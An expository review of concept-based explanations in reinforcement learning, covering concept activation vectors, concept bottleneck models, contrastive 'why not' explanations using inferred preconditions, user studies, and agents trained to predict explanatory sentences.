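# Concept-based explanations in reinforcement learning: do they help agents learn and users understand?

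## Reinforcement learning, concepts and the two claimed benefits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. It has produced strong players of Atari games, Go and StarCraft II, as well as controllers for robots. Most such agents now compute their decisions with deep neural networks, whose inner workings appear only as numbers. Research in explainable reinforcement learning tries to make the agents' behaviour understandable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in this field. One approach explains decisions through concepts, which are properties that people can understand and that apply in many different situations, such as "threatens to win" in a board game. Researchers have claimed that such explanations both help agents learn better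 and help people better understand the agent or its task.

### A Connect 4 board as a learning problem

In Connect 4, two players take turns dropping tokens into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four tokens wins. The *state* is the position on the board. The *actions* are the columns that still have room. After each action, the agent reaches a new state and receives a *reward*, a number that the task's designer assigns to the outcome, such as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every earlier move. A reward is *sparse* if it arrives rarely, often only at the end of the task, as it does here. The *policy*, $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$.

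The agent's aim is the largest total reward over the whole game. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes early rewards count for more than late ones, so that the total, or return, is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a win on the present move is worth 1 and a win three moves later about 0.73. Two functions estimate how much return the agent can expect. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a$ and follows the policy afterwards. In the notation of Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the two fit together like this:

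$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a), \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

$R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability that the action leads to state $s'$.

Suppose the opponent has three tokens in a row and needs only column 6 to win, while the agent has no winning move. If the opponent's reply counts as part of the environment, every other column loses at once and has a Q-value of −1. Playing column 6 brings no immediate reward, but the game continues. If the resulting position has a value of 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9, the Q-value of column 6 is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A policy that plays column 6 nine times out of ten gives the present position a value of 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × (−1), or about 0.31.

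### One move, three explanations

The agent plays column 6, and someone watching asks why. An explanation by *input features* marks the parts of the input that the decision depended on. For Atari games, researchers have altered the pixels of a frame and recorded how the policy changed. On the Connect 4 board, this method would shade the cells, presumably darkest on the opponent's three tokens and the gap beside them. The viewer would still have to work out how those cells are related. Cheng and colleagues find that such methods are often limited to low-level features and explain little about the decision itself.

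People can also misread the shading. In an early test, reported in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on photographs with captions written into them, so that a network could rely on the picture, the caption or both. They removed the captions to find out which each network used, then showed 50 people maps of the important pixels. People got the right answer from the maps 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The test covered two kinds of pixel map and no game-playing agents, so it suggests that such maps can mislead people but doesn't measure how well people read them for game-playing agents.

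An explanation of the Connect 4 move by *action values* would state that column 6 is worth 0.45 and every other column −1. This is accurate, but it tells a novice only which column is best, not why. Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, therefore do not count "higher Q-value" as a concept. They want a domain expert's translation of it, such as "capturing a queen" in chess. Their *concept-based* explanation of the Connect 4 move is "Play column 6 because it blocks the opponent from a win". The same reason applies to many other boards, so a player can use it in later games.

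### Where the concept approach comes from

Concepts came to reinforcement learning from image classification, where Kim and colleagues introduced the *concept activation vector* in a 2018 conference paper. To test whether a trained network relies on stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations, the network's internal numbers, at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's dividing plane and points to the striped side. For each zebra picture $x$, the analyst computes the directional derivative $\nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$, which measures how fast the zebra score $h$ rises when the activations $f(x)$ move slightly in the direction of $v$. The concept's score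 is the share of zebra pictures with a positive derivative. Because any random set of pictures yields some vector, Kim and colleagues repeated the classifier's training, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts whose scores differed consistently from 0.5. The network needs no retraining. However, according to *Explaining Explainability* (2024), vectors for one concept at different layers are not equivalent and can give contradictory scores, so the answer may depend on which layer the analyst picks.

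*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) built the concepts into the network instead. One part of the model, $g$, predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and another, $f$, predicts the answer from that list alone, so the model computes $f(g(x))$. For knee x-rays, the concepts were ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, and the answer was the severity of arthritis. In a *concept intervention*, a user overwrites a predicted concept and sees how the answer changes. Replacing just two predicted findings with the true ones reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. The bottleneck model was no less accurate than an ordinary network on the x-rays but slightly less accurate on bird photographs, where its best version misclassified 19.9% against the ordinary network's 17.5%. The method requires people to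 annotate the training data with concepts.

The correct values in that experiment came from the dataset, not from users. The design's appeal also depends on the predicted concepts meaning what their names suggest. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported that the concepts corresponded to nothing meaningful in the input, so a unit labelled "wing colour" might not depend on the wing. Some later variants, reviewed in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), deliberately use information that the concepts do not capture, which weakens the argument that the concepts account for the answer.

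As for users, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 705 people. In one, people told two sparrow species apart. They were right 73% of the time unaided, 79% with only the model's answer, and 83% with concepts they could change. The difference between 79% and 83% was not significant. It grew to 86% against 79% and became significant when the researchers excluded the third of participants who never interacted with a concept, but those who remained may have been more motivated. In the other experiment, people sorted fraudulent emails from legitimate ones. The concepts, such as "time pressure", were partly a matter of judgement, and they did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with the model's answer alone.

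### Why sequences of decisions are harder to explain

Someone can check a classifier's answer about a picture against a label, but a move in a game usually has no such label, and its worth depends on what happens afterwards. A token in the centre column may not affect the outcome until ten moves later. The Q-value accounts for this delayed effect, but it combines every possible continuation into a single number, which does not show why the value is high. Das and colleagues give the example of a pawn move that prepares the capture of a rook two moves later, and they exclude such cases from their definition of a concept-based explanation. That is a considerable gap, since preparatory moves are arguably the ones a novice most needs help with.

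Some concepts also exist only across several steps. Robots and video-game agents act at high frequency, so "bend arm" describes a run of states and actions rather than a single motor command, and whoever writes the explanation has to decide where the run starts and stops. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal. A person who got one explanation per action would have hundreds to read and might still miss the plan. The target of an explanation therefore matters, and Saulières sorts the field by whether explanations cover the whole policy, a particular sequence, or one action in one situation.

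### Two claims that need separate evidence

The claimed benefit for the agent is that concept-based explanations make it learn faster or better. When rewards are sparse, a Connect 4 agent that blocks an opponent's win gets no immediate sign that the move was good. A training procedure that can recognise the concept "blocks an opponent win" can add a small reward immediately. Adding intermediate rewards to the task's own rewards to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*. Another method is *auxiliary prediction*, in which the agent has to predict the explanation as an extra output. This is meant to improve its internal representation. The evidence for the claimed benefit comes from learning curves, which show how much training agents need to reach the same strength with and without the explanations.

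Testing the claim about people requires experiments on people. Das and colleagues combined both claims in one system, loosely inspired by the protégé effect from psychology, the observation that explaining material to another student helps the explainer learn it. But either claim could be true without the other. The extra rewards might help an agent even if no human ever read the sentences, in which case the concepts would be a convenient way to write a reward function. A novice might also benefit from a sentence that wasn't used to train the agent.

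### What it means for a person to understand

"Understanding" in this literature can mean that a person can predict what the agent will do, spot its errors, or do the task better. Experiments measure these abilities in different ways.

To test *prediction*, researchers show participants a state and an explanation and ask what the agent will do next. Gyevnar and Towers grant that this is easy to score, but participants may guess, the explanation must not mention the action, and over long horizons the next action reveals little. Researchers can instead train several agents on different reward functions and ask participants which goal a given agent pursues. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) did this with 100 participants in a Pacman game, on the grounds that agents learn to maximise reward over an episode rather than to make a particular next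 move. Participants also rated their understanding and how easily they identified the goal, but these ratings did not correlate with their accuracy. This supports Gyevnar and Towers' complaint that researchers too often rely on *self-report*, a participant's own rating of understanding, trust, satisfaction or improvement.

*Spotting errors* is closer to what an engineer or a supervisor needs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial that used a modified version of the open-world game Crafter. It tested whether 70 people, 37 with explanations and 33 without, could identify what in the agent's surroundings had led it to a wrong or unexpected action.

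*Task performance* is how well a person does the task after seeing explanations. Das and colleagues have people play unaided, watch an expert agent with explanations, and then play unaided again. Bogani and colleagues note that this design tests explanations as a training tool, whereas in their experiments the support stayed on the screen while people decided. Both designs need a comparison group, because people can score well without explanations.

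Success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on another. Someone who has learned to "block the opponent" will play Connect 4 better but may still be unable to predict how this agent opens a game. An engineer might be able to predict every mistake the agent makes and still be a weak player.

### Fidelity

*Fidelity* is how accurately an explanation describes what actually determined the agent's action. Better learning curves and better human scores do not establish fidelity. "Blocks an opponent win" can be a true description of column 6 even if the network chose the column because of some other pattern that tends to accompany threats. A novice who reads that explanation still learns to block. In contrast, a novice would learn nothing from a complete printout of the network's weights, even though it leaves nothing out.

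Some tests of fidelity are stricter than others. *ReShap* (2026), which imitates an opaque policy with an interpretable one, defines fidelity as the percentage of states in which the two choose the same action. *xSRL* (2024) also measured agreement on actions, as well as on estimated values, and reported these scores separately from its user studies. For one agent under adversarial attack, agreement on actions dropped to 42.8%. But two policies can choose the same action for different reasons, so agreement on actions is weaker evidence than the definition of fidelity requires. A stricter test, which Cheng and colleagues describe as common practice, removes whatever the explanation identified as critical and checks whether the agent performs worse. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which studies robot policies that write out their reasoning before they act, makes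 the same distinction between *behavioural* faithfulness, which an observer can judge from the written traces, and *mechanistic* faithfulness, which requires interventions to show that the reasoning helps to cause the action. Intervening on a concept in a bottleneck model tests mechanistic faithfulness.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) adds the requirement that a good explanation should reveal the preferences of the particular policy, not general knowledge of the game. By that standard, the sentence about column 6 reveals little, because any competent player would block there. Someone who knew the rules of Connect 4 could have written it without seeing the agent play.

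## Explaining rejected actions in the user's own vocabulary

People who question a plan usually have another one in mind. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) cites several studies in which their questions took the form "Why did you do this instead of that?" An answer has to address that alternative in words the person understands. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) built a system to give such answers. The user supplies a list of concepts and proposes another plan, and the system replies that this plan would fail because some condition does not hold, or that it would cost more.

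### The forerunner: policy summaries in logical predicates

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, had already described a robot's behavior using such concepts, in the form of *predicates*, statements that are either true or false in a given state. Their method compares the states in which the robot takes an action with those in which it doesn't, and looks for the shortest logical formula that separates the two groups. A sentence template then turns the formula into English. For a Connect 4 agent, the result might be "plays column 6 when the opponent threatens to win there and the agent cannot win at once". Hayes and Shah applied the method to hand-written control rules and to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, and reported that it helped non-experts diagnose faults.

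Sreedharan and colleagues object that a summary of this kind describes the states in which an agent chooses an action but not why. Someone who asks why the agent didn't play column 3 would learn only that it plays column 3 in other states. Their own system draws its reasons from what the task requires for each action and what each action costs.

### From the question to a missing precondition

Sreedharan and colleagues' main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game. The agent starts on the highest platform and has to reach a key. It plans to go down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and then fetch the key, at a total cost of 20. A user asks why it doesn't walk left instead of jumping. The researchers call the user's alternative the *foil*.

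The system first runs the foil in the agent's own model of the game, which can be a simulator or a neural network. The run stops beside the skull, where "move left" leads to an invalid state, a category that includes the agent's death. This shows that the foil fails, but the model represents the state as 256 bytes of game memory, which would mean nothing to the user.

To translate the bytes, Sreedharan and colleagues trained one classifier for each concept, meaning any yes-or-no fact that the user considers relevant to the task. State2Explanation, by Das and colleagues, later set a stricter standard for concepts. The classifier for "skull on left" learned from states in which the skull was on the agent's left and states in which it wasn't. There were 546 positive examples and twice as many negative ones, with 30% of them held back for testing. The Montezuma classifiers were right 99.72% of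 the time on average. The researchers also added the negation of every concept, such as "skull not on left".

A *precondition* is something that must be true for an action to be possible. The missing precondition must be among the concepts that are false in the failing state, so the search starts with all of those. Suppose they are "skull not on left", "on ladder" and "holding key". The system takes random walks from states along the plan and tries "move left" in the states it reaches. If the agent can move left without the key, then holding the key is not a precondition. If it can move left on open ground, neither is being on a ladder. In symbols, each sampled state $s$ in which the action works reduces the set of candidates $H$ to

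$$H \cap \mathbb{C}(s),$$

where $\mathbb{C}(s)$ is the set of concepts that are true in $s$. Only "skull not on left" remains, and the user gets the answer: "move left" failed because the precondition "skull not on left" was false. Since the random walks stay near the plan, the search finds a rule for that part of the game and not necessarily for all of it.

If no candidate remains, the user's list lacks the concept that would explain the failure. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book that works through the same example, suggests showing the user the state where the action fails beside one where it succeeds, and asking what is present only in the second. This works if the user knows the concept but forgot to list it. The book identifies no general method for teaching people a concept they don't have.

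Only some of the concepts in these experiments came from users. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers wrote the concepts, ten for each of two levels. For Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target, they asked 13 graduate students to play two modified versions and describe what seemed relevant. The students came up with 25 distinct concepts for one version and 38 for the other, and the researchers used 18 and 32 of these, respectively. Other students then judged the explanations, so no participant saw an explanation in words they had supplied.

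### When the alternative works but costs more

The user might instead propose attacking the skull, an action Sreedharan and colleagues added to the original game for illustration. This foil reaches the key, so no precondition is missing. The explanation is that attacking while the skull is on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

The words "at least" reflect how they define the cost of an action $a$ given some concepts:

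$$C^{abs}(\{c_1, \dots, c_k\}, a) = \min \{\, C(s,a) : c_1, \dots, c_k \text{ are all true in } s \,\}$$

To explain why the agent rejected the user's alternative plan (the foil), the system gives a minimum cost for each action in it, which is the lowest cost of that action in any state where the named concepts hold. For each step of the foil, the search finds the concept that gives the highest minimum, then adds up the minimums. If the sum exceeds the cost of the agent's plan, the foil must cost more and the search stops. Otherwise, the search allows two concepts per step, then three. Trying fewer concepts first keeps the explanation short. The system estimates each minimum from a sample, so a claim such as "this action costs at least 500" is wrong if the sample misses a state where the concepts hold and the action costs less.

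### Confidence when the classifiers err

Elimination is fragile even with accurate classifiers, because a single false negative among hundreds of samples removes the true precondition. With some of the less accurate classifiers, this happened and the search ended with no candidates. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore gave each candidate a probability and discarded the candidate only when its probability fell below 0.01.

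Let $q$ be the current probability that a concept is a precondition, and $p$ the share of all sampled states in which the concept is true. A real precondition is true whenever the action works. An irrelevant concept should be true in those states about as often as anywhere else, which is $p$. If the system samples a state where the action works and the concept is true, Bayes' rule gives the new probability

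$$q' = \frac{q}{q + p\,(1-q)}$$

If $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, one such state raises the probability to 0.53, ten raise it to 0.74, and fifty raise it to more than 0.99.

Now suppose the classifier is wrong 1% of the time and outputs "absent" for a concept in a state where the action worked. If the concept is a real precondition, the chance of that output is 0.01. If the concept is irrelevant, the chance is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99, or 0.108. The probability that the concept is a precondition drops from 0.5 to about 0.08, not to zero, and it takes a second such output to push it below the cutoff.

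In the experiments, the search found the expected precondition for all four Montezuma foils. But average confidence was only about 0.50 for the three foils from the first level, including the one with the skull, compared with 0.86 for the fourth. The skull is rarely on the agent's left, so "skull not on left" is true almost everywhere, and finding it true in states where the agent can move left is weak evidence that it is a precondition. If a concept is true in 99.95% of states, even 100 consistent samples raise its probability only from 0.5 to 0.51. The search selected the correct concept because the samples ruled out the other candidates. Sreedharan and colleagues intend the system to give only explanations above a confidence threshold, and a threshold of 0.6 would have suppressed the correct explanation about the skull. The cost explanations in Sokoban had average confidences above 0.99.

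The calculations in these experiments also treat the concepts as independent of one another, although Sreedharan and colleagues found that many of the students' concepts were correlated or described the same thing. No sample would rule out a concept that always accompanies the real precondition, so the user might hear the wrong reason.

A larger question is whether the explanation is faithful to the agent's reasoning. The confidence score measures whether the explanation is true of the agent's model of the task, and Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons correctly from that model. They acknowledge that if it doesn't, the explanation could lead people to trust the agent too much. Their experiments could hardly test this assumption because they produced the foils, and for Sokoban the plans too, by playing the games themselves. The answer about the skull may therefore be true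 of the game without being the agent's reason for rejecting the action.

### What students preferred and how they played

The user studies involved 100 students. In the first, each participant saw a plan, a foil and two explanations, and chose the more useful explanation. For failed foils, one explanation gave the missing precondition, and the other showed only the action that failed and the state in which it failed. Of 20 participants, 19 preferred the missing precondition. For costly foils, one explanation used concepts and the other listed the exact cost of every action. According to the paper's appendix, 14 of 20 participants preferred the concept explanation, and they rated its completeness at 3.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 5. The main results table has 16 of 20 instead. In a two-sided binomial test, the preference is significant with 16 participants (p ≈ 0.01) but not with 14 (p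 ≈ 0.12).

These choices show that students liked to be given a reason, even when it made the text longer, but not that anyone understood the game better. The near-unanimous vote for preconditions is unsurprising because the only other option gave no reason. The list of exact costs was a stronger alternative, and the preference was weaker in that comparison.

The second study measured participants' performance in a version of Sokoban where they had to turn on a switch before they could push the box. Nobody told them this rule in advance. Whenever they tried an action whose precondition was not met, the game showed an explanation and restarted. One group read the missing precondition. The other saw a saliency map highlighting the pixels important to a trained agent, which always included the switch. Sreedharan and colleagues asked both groups to finish within three minutes and offered bonuses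 for the fastest times. They collected 60 responses and discarded 12 from people who did not report looking at the explanation.

| Explanation | Participants | Average time (seconds) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 43.8 ± 12.6 | 35.9 ± 9.7 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.2 ± 61.7 | 52.6 ± 11.1 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps). A few very slow players may account for much of the large gap in time, because the saliency group's interval is so wide that some of its members must have taken well over three minutes. The number of steps is probably the better measure, and the saliency group needed about one and a half times as many.

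This is stronger evidence than the preference votes, because the participants had to use what they had learned. But they had learned a rule of the game, and a sentence stating the rule taught it faster than a picture from which people had to infer it. Without a group that got no explanation, we can't tell how much the sentences helped and how much the maps hindered. The participants also didn't have to predict what an agent would do. The study left out cost explanations, for which the preference was less certain, so we don't know whether they improve play. Ratings and performance can diverge, as they did in the Pacman experiment, but we can't compare them person by person here because different people supplied the two kinds of data.

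### Later answers to "why not?"

Later work has come closer to testing whether people understand the policy itself. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended Hayes and Shah's approach to teams of agents, answering questions about when agents take an action, why they don't, and what they do under given conditions. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) points out that these answers describe the paths agents are likely to take rather than one particular run. Someone who asks why a robot failed on a particular run may therefore be told what such robots usually do.

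*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) deals with agents that act separately and see only their own surroundings. Which of two tasks came first is often unclear in that setting, so the explanations separate what *must* happen from what *may* need to happen. If a user asks why two robots don't complete task C when only task A is done, the system might answer that task B may need to be completed. This resembles a missing precondition, but the system infers it from simulated runs of the agents' policies. In a test, 21 people predicted the agents' behaviour significantly better with these explanations than with an adapted version of Hayes and Shah's method, and also rated them higher. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since the older one was designed for a single agent and the researchers simply merged its answers for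 each robot.

Another way to answer "why not?" is to keep the user's action and change the state, generating a similar situation in which the agent would have taken that action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* did this without named concepts, and its explanations helped people in the Crafter trial find the cause of a failure. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied such *counterfactual* explanations in reinforcement learning only to simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. Sreedharan and colleagues used environments that were no more realistic. They argue that their method would also work in games with an element of chance, but they tested it only on deterministic ones.

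The agent learns nothing from these explanations. *Bridging the Gap* uses the classifiers and inferred preconditions only to communicate with the user, and the agent's policy doesn't change. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that a user who understands the agent's reasons could advise it or correct a faulty model, but they ran no experiment to test this.

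## Agents that learn better by predicting explanations

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained agents to predict explanatory sentences about their situation while they learned a task from reward. The agents earned no extra reward for the sentences, so this is auxiliary prediction, whereas Das and colleagues used reward shaping in State2Explanation. In most of the experiments, agents that predicted the sentences solved the task about 90% of the time, while agents without them did barely better than chance.

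### Finding the odd one out

The agent is in a room with four objects and has to pick the one that is unique in some respect. One of the paper's examples looks like this:

| Object | Colour | Shape | Texture | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | purple | pentagon | patterned | large |
| 2 | green | pentagon | patterned | small |
| 3 | purple | triangle | solid | small |
| 4 | purple | triangle | solid | large |

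Object 2 is the right choice because it is the only green one. Every other feature appears in two objects or, like purple, in three, so the agent has to consider all four objects. If it overlooked object 4, object 1 would seem to be the only large one and object 3 the only triangle. Nothing in the room indicates that colour is the feature that matters, and in the next episode it might be texture. The agent gets a reward of 1 for picking the odd one out and 0 for any other object.

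A *property explanation* describes the object next to the agent before the agent chooses. For object 2, it would be something like "this is a small green patterned pentagon". A *reward explanation* comes after the choice and explains why it was right or wrong, such as "correct because it is uniquely green". If the agent picked object 1, the reward explanation would list every property that object shares with others, as in "incorrect because other objects are purple, patterned, pentagons or large".

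Lampinen and colleagues count both kinds of sentence as explanations because they connect the situation and the agent's behaviour to the structure of the task. They concede that the boundary is vague. The property sentences are really descriptions, while the reward sentences give reasons why a choice was correct, but not why the agent made it.

The room had a 2D and a 3D version. The 2D version was a nine-by-nine grid seen from above, in which objects differed in colour, texture, shape and position, such as in a corner or against a wall. In the 3D version, objects differed in size instead of shape, and the agent had a first-person view, so it often had to compare an object in front of it with others it had seen earlier.

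### An extra output

The agent's network has a visual part, which processes the image, and a memory, which combines the result with what the agent saw before. Several outputs, called heads, use the memory's contents. One chooses the action, another estimates the value of the state, and the explanation head produces a sentence word by word. Leaving aside a further head that reconstructs the image, training minimises

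$$L = L_{RL} + \beta L_{expl}, \qquad L_{expl} = -\sum_i \log p(w_i \mid h, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

$L_{RL}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, $h$ is the memory's output, and $w_i$ is the $i$-th word of the correct sentence. The weight $\beta$ was about 0.03 in the main experiments. If the correct word is "green" and the head gives it a probability of 0.1, that word adds 2.3 to the explanation loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.1.

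To reduce this loss, training adjusts the explanation head, the memory and the visual part. The action head also uses the memory and the visual part, and the explanations can affect the agent's choices only through these shared parts. The agent doesn't receive explanations as input, so it doesn't need them after training.

### Results with and without explanations

The table gives the average percentage of correct choices at the end of training, with the standard deviation across runs. The last two rows are for a harder task, in which agents could change the objects.

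| Task | Runs per group | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, 2D | 5 | 91.3 ± 0.7 | 61.9 ± 2.2 |
| Odd one out, 3D | 3 | 92.7 ± 1.4 | 29.5 ± 0.7 |
| Changing objects, easy | 4 | 96.9 ± 0.3 | 24.0 ± 0.6 |
| Changing objects, hard | 4 | 90.5 ± 1.6 | 24.6 ± 1.2 |

Picking one of four objects at random would give 25%, so the 3D agents learned almost nothing without explanations. A badly chosen learning rate probably wasn't the reason, because the researchers tuned it separately for the two groups.

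The 62% in 2D is more informative. Agents without explanations solved the task when position was the relevant feature and partly learned to solve it when colour was, but they never learned shape or texture. Agents with explanations learned all four features. In a variant where only position and colour ever mattered, agents learned just as fast without explanations as with them. In another, where only shape and texture mattered, agents without explanations made some progress, though they had learned neither feature in the full task. The easy features seem to have kept them from learning the hard ones, although these two variants had only two runs per condition.

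### When several features predict the reward equally well

In the next experiment, the correct object during training had a unique colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn every reward by attending to any one of these features alone. Lampinen and colleagues then tested the agents in rooms where one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique feature.

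Agents trained without explanations picked the object with the unique colour 55.4% of the time, the unique shape 24.2% and the unique texture 15.4%. Agents trained to predict explanations that mentioned only one feature picked the object unique in that feature 95.5% of the time for colour, 87.5% for shape and 86.2% for texture. Each condition had three runs.

This experiment shows most clearly that predicting explanations changes what an agent learns as well as how fast it learns, because the reward was the same in every condition and only the explanations differed. Whoever writes the explanations can therefore determine how the agent behaves in situations that training didn't cover. That is useful if the writer knows which feature matters, but an explanation that named an irrelevant feature would presumably steer the agent just as well, as long as that feature correlated with reward during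 training.

### Changing objects to discover the rule

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether explanations could help agents learn to experiment. Each episode now had four trials with one hidden rule, for example that only shape counts. In the first three trials, no object was unique, but the agent had a "magic wand" that could change the colour, shape or texture of one object. If the agent made an object's shape unique, picked that object and got a reward, it could infer that shape was the relevant feature. In the last trial, the wand no longer worked, and three of the objects were each unique in a different respect. A correct choice in that trial was worth 10 points, compared with 1 in the earlier trials, so the agent could score more by using the earlier trials to find the rule.

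On the easy levels, all the objects started out alike, and the agent only had to change one and pick it. On the hard levels, the features came in pairs. With two red and two blue objects, for example, the agent had to turn one red object blue and then pick the other red one, which was now unique.

Agents with explanations learned both levels, while agents without them stayed at chance. However, the explanations in this experiment included the hidden rule, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares", so during training the network had to predict the fact that the agent was supposed to discover. The agent still had to find the rule by itself in later episodes, when there was no text. But such explanations nearly give away the answer, and someone who only watched the agent would have to work out the rule before writing them.

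### What made the explanations useful

Agents benefited from the sentences only when they had to predict them. Agents that received the sentences as input but didn't have to predict them did no better than agents without explanations. Agents that did both did worse than agents that only predicted the sentences, presumably because they could copy the text from input to output without working out how the objects were related.

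The content of the explanations also mattered. In one control, agents had to predict a random sentence on about a tenth of the steps. The sentence could have occurred in the same room but was unrelated to what the agent was doing. These agents learned the basic 2D task much more slowly and did not learn the wand task at all. Sentences drawn from all possible rooms did not help on any task, so predicting structured text can't by itself account for the benefit. The same-room control is less conclusive because an agent could not know which of several sentences to expect, which made them harder to predict as well as less relevant to its behaviour.

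In the main 2D experiment, both groups also learned to reconstruct the image they saw, which contains far more information than a sentence, but the group without explanations still got stuck at 62%. Agents that predicted explanations without reconstructing images still did well. Some agents spent half their episodes practising the concepts by following instructions such as "red", which meant finding the red object, but they learned the odd-one-out task no better than agents without this practice.

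The best type of explanation depended on the task. In 2D, either type was enough, but agents learned faster with both. Property explanations were more useful in 3D, perhaps because they helped the agent store what it had seen. On the hard wand levels, agents learned nothing without reward explanations. Many of these comparisons had only two or three runs per condition, so small differences mean little.

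### Why prediction can help when the reward is unchanged

An agent could learn the correct policy from the reward alone, given enough training, and Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that explanations are necessary. But learning this way is difficult because a reward of 0 for object 1 doesn't show whether the agent misjudged the colours, forgot an object or compared the wrong features. The explanation specifies which features the object shares with others. To predict it, the network has to represent those features and how they compare across objects, and the action head can then use the same information. Consistent with this account, the agents learned to predict much of the text well before they mastered the task.

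Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, give a mathematical version of the argument for language models that predict critiques of their own answers. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ and earns nothing otherwise. Only successes then affect learning. Even if every success pushes a parameter in the same direction with the same strength $c$, the average push is $\varepsilon c$, while its typical size, the root mean square, is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,c$. The ratio of signal to noise in one attempt is therefore at most

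$$\frac{\varepsilon c}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,c} = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

Averaging over $N$ attempts improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so a model with success rate $\varepsilon$ needs roughly $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to estimate which direction to update in. At a success rate of 0.1%, that is about a thousand attempts. A critique, however, gives the model something to learn from after every failure.

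Rare success can't be the main problem in the odd-one-out task, because a random choice is right a quarter of the time. A second part of the analysis fits this task better. Even successful attempts may barely change some aspects of the network's internal representation, and predicting text can change those same aspects. The proof assumes that the model's attempts keep coming from its initial policy, and it establishes only that the representation changes, not that the reward goes up.

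### Explanations from the simulator

In all of Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the simulator generated the explanations from the exact features of every object and the correct answer. People could write such explanations, but the agents began with no knowledge of language and needed a great many repetitions. The experiments don't show how well the method would work with fewer explanations or flawed ones. All the tasks were also variants of the odd-one-out problem. Lampinen and colleagues expect that predictions without language could serve the same purpose, and other researchers have since used visual concepts as training targets.

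The paper suggests that an agent's explanations might help people interpret its behaviour, but the study had no human participants. It therefore didn't test whether people could use the predicted sentences to anticipate what the agent would do. It's also uncertain whether the explanations are faithful, because the feature named in a sentence may not have determined the action, even though both the sentence and the action come from the same memory. The experiment with confounded features provides some evidence that it did, since agents chose according to the feature they had learned to explain. Intervening on that feature inside the network would be a stricter test.

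### Later tests on agents

Predicting explanations also helps agents that learn by imitation instead of from reward. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate an expert in the odd-one-out tasks. Predicting explanations again helped the agents learn to experiment, and after confounded training they again chose according to the feature in their explanations. The researchers also gave a text version of the task to a language model with 70 billion parameters, without training it further. The model could apply the strategy to a new kind of feature only if the worked examples in its prompt included explanations or reasoning. Explanations given as input can therefore help a network that, unlike the agents in the earlier experiments, has already learned language.

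Earlier work on text classification had a less favourable result. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) tested a model that retrieved explanations as extra information. Explanations naming the causal feature didn't help, even when that feature and a misleading one were uncorrelated, but fuller explanations did. According to Lampinen and colleagues, the same work found no improvement from training models to predict explanations.

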